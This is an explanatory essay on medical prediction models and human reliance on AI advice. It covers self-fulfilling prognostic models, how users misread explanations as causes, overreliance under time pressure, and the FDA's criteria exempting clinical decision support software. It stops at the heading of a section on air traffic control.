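In the asthma case, doctors noticed the danger because the rule contradicted what they knew. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a harmful policy that seems medically reasonable. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it helped.

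An example with invented numbers shows why the hospital might not notice. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and at first they all get radiotherapy.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model now appears better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it is in use. They prove that this happens whenever a hospital switches from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, as long as the treatment harms neither group. If the treatment had been helping the patients who lose it, the new policy also harms them.

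An explanation would not have prevented this. "Fast-growing tumour: lower chance of survival" is faithful to the model and matches the textbooks, so a doctor has no reason to object. But it leaves out how much radiotherapy helps each group.

A useful model can also appear inaccurate. If home visits prevent a quarter of readmissions, only about 26% of patients with a predicted risk of 34% will come back, and the readmission model will seem to overestimate risk. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent readmissions.

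Calibration, the match between predicted and actual percentages, gives more warning. Under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction has not changed any decision that mattered. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but the hospital would observe 30%, which should prompt questions. If the developers respond by retraining the model on the new records, it will predict 30% and the warning will disappear, but these patients will still go without treatment.

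The asthma mistake would have been easier to detect afterwards. If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, those patients' death rate would have risen well above everyone else's, and the model's ranking would have been visibly wrong. In the invented table, though, detecting the mistake this way would have taken up to 126 extra deaths.

This research consists of proofs, simulations and a hypothetical case, not observations of harmed patients. The proofs cover a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical case, a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients who had received stem-cell transplants might die more often because they no longer get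 one. If artificial lungs improved, nobody would find out that these patients could now benefit from them.

In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures whether using the model helps patients, not the effect of radiotherapy. To estimate that effect, they suggest models designed to predict outcomes under each treatment. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other things change at the same time.

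### Do people read explanations as causes?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Some participants learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. Others also read counterfactual explanations, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a higher salary. Participants rated how well each of nine factors goes with a high salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom change it.

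People who saw the explanations gave stronger recommendations than those who saw only the prediction, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how well the factors predict salary. The explanations therefore seem to have affected beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was small in the first experiment (93 participants) but appeared again in the second (271 participants). In the second experiment, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations don't show what causes higher salaries. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level given by people who had seen no explanation.

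In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested SHAP by interviewing nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell which inputs had counted most. But four thought the contributions showed how changing an input would change the prediction, and three used the plus and minus signs as advice on what to change. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

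The team then tested 316 people online. Participants could answer four of the ten questions from the explanation, and for the other six the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who saw SHAP values with a brief note on their meaning got 49.3% of all the questions and 67.6% of the answerable ones right, which works out to about 37% on the other six. A different group had practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation couldn't answer a question and then showed them one that could. Their scores work out to about 73% on those six questions.

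They also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. The session took them about 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot. That may be acceptable for training, but it is too long to repeat for each patient in an emergency department. The study also tested beliefs about the model's response, not about causes in the world, so some of those who passed could still believe that a higher score means a better borrower.

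Both studies used lay participants. In a field experiment at a public employment service, professional counsellors used a model that predicted long-term unemployment, and some of them also saw SHAP values. Their decisions were worse when the explanation showed an input that conflicted with what they already believed. The researchers think the conflict draws attention away from other relevant inputs. A doctor who reads "asthma: lower risk" might be similarly distracted, even if she never considers sending the patient home.

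### Association, assumed cause or tested effect

Each line of an explanation that someone might act on should show what kind of evidence supports it. The examples below use the invented pneumonia figures and an invented trial.

| Label | What supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A pattern in past records | "Patients with asthma died less often (7% against 11%). Nine in ten had intensive care. Not a reason to withhold it." |
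| Assumed cause | Records plus a causal graph that someone has written down | "Estimated risk without intensive care: 20%. Assumes that the records include everything that influenced who received it." |
| Tested effect | A trial or a comparably strong study | "In a trial with similar patients, early antibiotics cut deaths from 12% to 9%." |

The second label should name the person or team responsible for the assumptions, so that a doctor who disagrees knows whom to ask. The third should describe the trial's participants, because an effect in one group of patients may not occur in another.

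A general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen probably isn't enough. Xuan and colleagues' participants had a note saying what the SHAP values meant, but when a question went beyond the explanation, they still answered it more often than they chose "cannot tell". The words "Not a reason to withhold it" rule out the particular mistake the doctor might make and take a second or two to read. A test with emergency doctors, using cases in which past care hides the danger, would show whether this wording works.

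Labelling the reasons, however carefully, doesn't correct the prediction. If the screen shows "7.4%" when a doctor is deciding whether to send an asthma patient home, she has the wrong number for that decision. The hospital needs a model that estimates the patient's risk without intensive care.

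## Logic puzzles under time pressure

Even an honestly labelled explanation helps only if the user has time to read it. A few experiments have varied the time available while keeping the task and the AI the same. Most used online volunteers and invented tasks, so they are weak evidence about any particular workplace, but this design lets researchers separate influences that occur together in real work.

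### Sick aliens and a 60-second clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked volunteers to act as doctors for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that another rule required. The medicine that covered the most symptoms scored 1, one that worked but covered fewer scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

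A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. Its explanation named the intermediate symptom behind the recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Another group's puzzles were a random mix of these two arrangements and no advice, and a smaller group never had advice.

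In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. About half had two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second clock turned red at zero, but participants could carry on.

| When the advice appeared | Score, no clocks | Time | Overreliance | Score, with clocks | Time | Overreliance |
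|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 86 s | – | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 s | 50% | 0.73 | 54 s | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants accepted. This includes accepting a medicine that worked but wasn't the best, which is a less serious error than following plainly wrong advice.

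Without time pressure, the timing of the advice made no significant difference to score, speed or overreliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately accepted 59% of the bad recommendations, compared with 41% for those who had to answer first, but they were also 14 seconds faster. Their scores were hardly any lower, because the AI was right more than half the time.

The better arrangement depends on what happens to untreated cases. At these speeds, a participant under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with immediate advice, scoring about 22 points. If they answered before seeing the advice, they would treat about 22 aliens and score about 17 points. Immediate advice is better if untreated patients are waiting. If the number of cases is fixed and mistakes are serious, a second opinion may be worth the extra 14 seconds per case, although the 0.02 difference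 in score per alien could easily be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Overreliance on immediate advice was 56% with the clock and 51% without it, not a significant difference. People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared, so a company that tests the same staff first under time pressure and then without it could underestimate its effect.

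Neither experiment included advice without an explanation, so the results show how time pressure affects the use of the two together, but not what the explanation contributed.

### Who benefits from being slowed down

Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by their rate of overreliance. The group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. The other group did not outscore both. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, because people who accept more bad advice tend to score lower. The researchers therefore also grouped people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, and the pattern largely held.

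The timing of advice also affected the two groups differently. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate advice. This suggests requiring a first answer only from over-reliers, and only on hard cases. But the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, which probably included only about two dozen over-reliers under time pressure. The researchers left testing such a system to future work.

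People's behaviour early in the session predicted who would over-rely on the model, but personality questionnaires barely did. That behaviour is easy to observe with puzzles because the researcher knows every answer. A hospital could identify a nurse who over-relies on the model only from cases where it later learned that the model was wrong.

### When a check is worth its time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. One way to write this is that a check pays when

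p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals the error in time to avoid the loss, L is the loss from a mistake and C is the cost of checking. Some people describe their own habits in much these terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decide whether to verify a language model's output according to the likely consequences of an error.

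Suppose a model recommends a new setting whenever a factory machine drifts. The recommendation is wrong one time in five, and a wrong setting ruins a batch worth €500, so following the model without checking costs €100 on average. Comparing the explanation with the gauges takes 20 seconds and reveals any error. If there is an error, the operator needs another 30 seconds to find the right setting. Entering a setting takes 15 seconds, each second of extra delay wastes €1 of material, and the batch is lost if the operator misses the deadline.

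With two minutes available, the check costs €20, plus €30 in the one case in five where the advice is wrong, for an average of €26. Checking therefore saves €74. With only 30 seconds available, an operator who checks loses every batch, even when the advice is right, because checking and entering the setting take 35 seconds.

Now suppose a better explanation lets the operator spot an error in five seconds. If she has two minutes, the average cost falls to €11. If she has 30 seconds, she has time to discover that the advice is wrong but not to find the right setting, so the faster check is useful only if she has a safe alternative. If she can stop the machine immediately at a cost of €150, the average cost is €35.

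| | Two minutes | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | €100 | €100 |
| 20-second check | €26 | €500 |
| 5-second check, with an emergency stop | €11 | €35 |

### Mazes with a highlighted path

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze highlighted. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

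In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path didn't reduce overreliance, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the path. The path had no clear effect in 25-by-25 mazes either. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

When the explanation gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, people over-relied more, about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw a path that turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

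The final experiment measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written explanation. That difference was worth less than two cents, so it is better evidence of which explanation they preferred than of how much they cared.

These explanations were unusually helpful because the path was a complete argument for the answer, and any error in it was visible. A SHAP chart, by contrast, doesn't show the discharge nurse that the emergency admissions were miscoded infusions, so she has to open the record to find out. A link to the record would make checking easier, while a longer explanation might not. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chatbots between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make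 it feel complete.

### Making people think first

Designers can also delay the advice so that people have to think before they see it, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 online participants to make photographed meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Some participants saw all this immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

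When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who first had to click, answer or wait. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% in the first group and 27% in the second, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI.

The delays did not improve performance across all the meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing people to think also makes them less likely to follow correct advice, which can cancel the benefit.

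On a five-point scale, users' wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with a delay and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, but they found the delayed versions significantly more complex. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the average fell from 3.75 without a delay to 3.44 with one, a statistically significant drop. These people's final choices also improved the most with a delay when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by asking them would probably reject the version that helped them.

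A 30-second wait uses a quarter of a two-minute budget and all of a 30-second one. *To Trust or to Think* found no significant differences between the three kinds of delay, so a button, which takes a second to press, may be the best to try when time is short. Requiring an answer first adds more time under time pressure than in an unhurried test. In the alien experiment, it added 3 seconds per puzzle without clocks and 14 seconds with them.

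Delayed advice can also arrive too late. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed trauma clinicians an AI's recommendations at the end of each case report. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. They also describe two earlier experiments which suggest that people in a hurry stick to whichever answer came first. When Rastogi and colleagues showed predictions at the start, people with less time were worse at moving away from the wrong ones. When Cao and colleagues showed recommendations after people had given a first answer, those with less time were less likely to accept them. Showing advice last therefore protects users from bad advice but risks their ignoring good advice, so it makes sense only if their own first answers are reasonably accurate.

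Designs that force people to think don't always work, even when there is time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments.

### Hotel reviews and the fear of losing money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared time pressure with financial pressure. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents. In one part of the experiment participants also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw words highlighted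 by LIME, and a third read a justification written by ChatGPT.

Accuracy fell under the time limit. Participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 seconds without a limit, so they hurried more than the deadline required. Operators may likewise think they have less time than they do, and a visible countdown could make this worse.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but accuracy hardly changed. Under this threat, people shown LIME's highlights became more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, while those shown ChatGPT's text became less likely. These differences could be noise, since neither pressure nor type of explanation significantly predicted such switches in the researchers' statistical models.

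The cost-benefit formula may explain why the extra effort achieved so little. People are right only about 55% of the time when judging whether a review is fake, and the explanations gave them little to check. LIME highlighted words such as "is", and ChatGPT could write a justification for either verdict. With q close to zero, checking isn't worthwhile, however large L is. The AI was also wrong about half of the reviews in the experiment, so following it was no more accurate than guessing at random.

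Higher stakes may even increase overreliance. Participants with more to lose in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) deliberated longer but tended to accept more wrong advice, whereas the larger bonus in the mazes reduced overreliance. Taking longer over a decision is therefore poor evidence that the user has checked the advice. Marusich and colleagues also found that extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably without making them more accurate.

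### Do trained people behave the same way?

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran a similar test with 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate and visual explanations. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

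The AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Their reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

In about 7% of cases, a participant first put an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, but then moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, but the average error in these cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. The figures come from only 19 cases in each condition. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some reversals may just reflect how much a pathologist's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next.

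Trained people also rely more on advice when rushed, at least in this task. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust", and uses one-hour and four-hour limits on programming tasks to validate a new measure of reliance. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

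The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to experienced operators. Participants in the alien puzzles had everything they needed on the screen, whereas an experienced operator may recognise a faulty reading at a glance or know that the model does badly in certain conditions. Such knowledge makes checking quicker and errors easier to find. The puzzles were also new to everyone, so participants may already have been thinking hard, which would leave less for an answer-first rule to improve. An operator might stop checking altogether after months of mostly correct advice, but a 20-minute experiment is too short to show this.

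The kind of pressure also differs, because a countdown applies to one image, while in a growing queue every second spent checking delays the next case. To find out whether staff have time for a 20-second check, an employer would have to time them at their usual workload, with some known errors among the recommendations.

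## Clinical software and the time to check its reasons

In the United States, clinical software is legally not a medical device, and so is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules, if a doctor or nurse can check the basis for its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the checking requirement, because the FDA assumes the user won't have time to check.

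### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on how the agency reads the law, and isn't itself binding. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
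2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A model that analyses chest X-rays is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. Software that advises patients is also a device, because the third criterion covers only software that advises professionals. The same is true of software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because those readings form a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information.

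Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but its developer has to follow the rules for devices, which may require clearance or approval first. A developer whose model works from ordinary records can avoid these rules by giving users enough information to check the model.

The fourth criterion now matters more because the FDA has relaxed its reading of the third. The agency's graphic of its 2022 policy listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. Under its January 2026 policy, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. At the FDA's March town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that a single risk score can qualify.

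Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. They call it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without first asking for public comment, as it did here.

### What an independent review needs

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

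- **Intended use:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** which data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they have to be.
- **Development and validation:** a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies.
- **This patient:** the relevant facts of the case, and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

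A SHAP chart would provide only part of the last item. It might show that a high blood pressure reading raised the estimate, but not whether anyone had tested the model on patients like this one. The guidance also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available.

In one of the FDA's examples of software that passes, the software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It shows the doctor how the patient's details match the criteria in the treatment guidelines and whether any expected input was missing. In an example that fails, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes from the FDA's document, the software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor has plenty of time but can't find out which parts of the record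 the software uses, whether the developer validated it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Three of the four kinds of information are the same for every patient. A doctor can read about the software's purpose, inputs and validation before she first uses it, and then needs only the patient's details when she makes a decision.

### The next 24 hours

According to the guidance, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The document contrasts similar products:

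| FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

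The two products in the first pair could have the same inputs and show the same explanation, but the guidance treats them differently because a doctor warned that a danger could arise in the next 24 hours may have to act before checking the prediction.

The FDA also bases its position on automation bias, which it says can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them. It says this bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information, but the only source it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Later evidence is mixed, as the research on time pressure showed. The rule does not depend on this claim, because professionals cannot complete a review that takes longer than the time they have, with or without automation bias.

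National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* explains that, under the September 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it supported a time-critical decision or issued a specific directive. The version of 6 January 2026 moved urgency to the fourth criterion but left a reference to it under the third. The FDA deleted that reference when it reissued the document on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent software hasn't changed.

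The new place makes more sense because urgent advice isn't necessarily an order. A doctor is free to disagree with it, but she may not have time to check whether she should. The move also means that an urgent risk score can't benefit from the FDA's new leniency, which applies only to software that meets the fourth criterion.

### How urgent is "time-critical"?

Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance specifies how little time makes a decision time-critical. The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care contexts. At the March town hall, an FDA official said that the 24-hour cardiovascular prediction fails because the professional doesn't have enough time, but that some software warning of harm within 24 hours may pass. Use in acute care doesn't determine whether a decision is time-critical. A developer who is unsure can ask the agency about a particular product.

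The discharge nurse's readmission model is hard to classify. It predicts readmission within 30 days, and booking the home visit an hour later won't be fatal. But the FDA's examples of devices for time-critical decisions include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, without giving a time limit for the prediction. The nurse also has only about a minute per patient, because of her workload, not a medical emergency. In the guidance's examples of software that passes, the FDA assumes that the user will have "sufficient time and training".

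The FDA could instead compare how long a review takes with how long users have. For example, if nine out of ten ward nurses could find an error planted in the record within 40 seconds, and they normally had 60, the software would pass. This would also give developers a reason to make checking faster. But the same product might pass in a quiet hospital and fail in a busy one, and its developer needs to know whether it passes before selling it to either.

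The guidance says that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but the official at the town hall said the FDA has no specific recommendations on which tests to use. The criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so software could meet it by providing a thorough explanation even if nobody opens it.

### Do clinicians notice when a model is wrong?

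The exemption assumes that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea, that explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

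Each participant received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each case, participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They judged the first two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations, which marked the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model's prediction.

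| Predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the starting level. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

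According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information. The participants also had the symptoms, test results and X-rays, and had been right 73% of the time using these without the model. They were answering a survey, with no patient waiting. Many apparently had enough information to reject the bad predictions but still followed them, which is a problem for the FDA's assumption even when clinicians have time.

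The study is a less direct test of the exemption. Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device with or without explanations. Marked areas on an image are also much less than the FDA asks for. A doctor who had read that a model performs badly in patients over 80 might have been more careful with an 85-year-old. This experiment doesn't show whether such a description would reduce errors in practice.

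Image explanations also added little in another study. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, or about 16% of those in the review, rated as having a low risk of bias.

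### Treatment advice in intensive care

A diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody may ever know whether a different treatment would have been better. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied a treatment decision of this kind with 24 intensive-care clinicians. The clinicians had to decide whether to change the fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) given to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

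The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. Each clinician treated four past patients on screen. They had no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth, a different chart compared five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each.

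The clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and said the chart increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three versions, compared with 33% when they couldn't see the advice. With 24 decisions per version, that is a difference of two decisions. The researchers had picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done, so agreement would probably be higher in ordinary use.

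The SHAP chart showed why the model had put the patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get the recommended treatment. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, which the chart didn't cover, and rejected the advice. Under the FDA's fourth criterion, a developer would also have to explain why the group should get that treatment, because the recommendation comes from that step.

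Half of the 24 clinicians chose parts of the advice to follow, and seven ignored it completely. One doctor agreed with the model about the general treatment and was then willing to let it set the amount of fluid, as "one less decision" to deal with. The exact amount is harder to check than the choice between fluids and vasopressors, so agreeing with the model on that choice may lead people to accept the amount it recommends.

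Eleven clinicians said they would want to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or doing an ultrasound scan to see whether fluids would help. This is a better check than rereading the model's inputs because it produces evidence the model didn't have. But it takes time, which a clinician may not have if the patient's blood pressure is falling.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin with sepsis. A screen showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation next to four kinds of explanation. The screen drew 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with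 unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be reliable with so few doctors.

The doctors read the explanations, looking at each one at least three times as much as they would have by chance. But how much they looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was. The scenarios lasted over five minutes on average, and a doctor with less time might skip the explanations.

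### When performance has to replace the check

The best argument for treating software for urgent decisions as a medical device is that if nobody can check it during an emergency, someone should check it beforehand. The doctor then needs to know how often the software is right, which has to be measured by testing it on many patients and can't be learned from an explanation of one prediction.

Suppose a hospital is considering an alarm that detects 80% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 5% of patients without sepsis. Immediate treatment does ten times as much good for a patient with sepsis as it does harm to one without. Treating every patient who sets off the alarm is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 11, or 9%, is real. Whether it meets that standard depends on where the hospital uses it:

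| Ward | Sepsis cases per 1,000 patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| General ward | 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Day surgery | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |

A hospital could tell staff in intensive care and on the general ward to start treatment when the sepsis alarm sounds, and leave the alarm switched off in day surgery. Staff could follow this policy without reading an explanation. The hospital would need to know the alarm's error rates and how common sepsis is on each ward, so a developer has to describe the patients in its validation studies.

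A model that misses most cases in one small group may still have a low overall error rate, so the hospital also needs results for different kinds of patient. Even those results can mislead if the records used to check the model contain wrong diagnoses. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. If the developer validates the model against similar records, many of its missed diagnoses in women will count as correct predictions. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the patients to discover the error.

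Treatment advice needs stronger evidence than an alarm does, because past outcomes also reflect how doctors chose treatments, as in the asthma case. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the value of their model's advice at 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the model would have recommended. No one had tested the model prospectively on patients. Several of the clinicians said their trust would depend on rigorous evidence that the model improved outcomes, and a SHAP chart could not replace that evidence.

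A 2026 guide for clinicians, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, also focuses on evidence about performance. It advises doctors to ask which decision a tool changes, whether its developers studied patients like theirs, how it compares with existing care and what happens when it is wrong. A doctor could go through these questions in an afternoon, long before the tool raises its first alarm.

Classifying software as a device doesn't guarantee that such evidence exists. The FDA's guidance defines which software the device rules cover, but other rules set what a developer must prove. The case for the boundary therefore depends on how strong those requirements are, and it would be weak if a sepsis alarm could reach the market without a study of how it performs on real wards.

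An urgent alarm can still give a reason if the doctor has time to use it. She can read "Blood pressure last recorded five hours ago" in a few seconds and know to measure it again. A list of ten factors that contributed to the alarm probably takes too long.

Developers can test whether such information helps by giving some users a false version. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested how faulty reasons affected the insulin doses doctors chose by shuffling the contributions in its explanations for ten cases without telling the doctors. The developer of a sepsis alarm could do the same in a simulated emergency. If doctors respond the same way to an old blood pressure reading and a fresh one, they aren't using the information to check the alarm.

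## Air traffic control: reasons before, during and after the event

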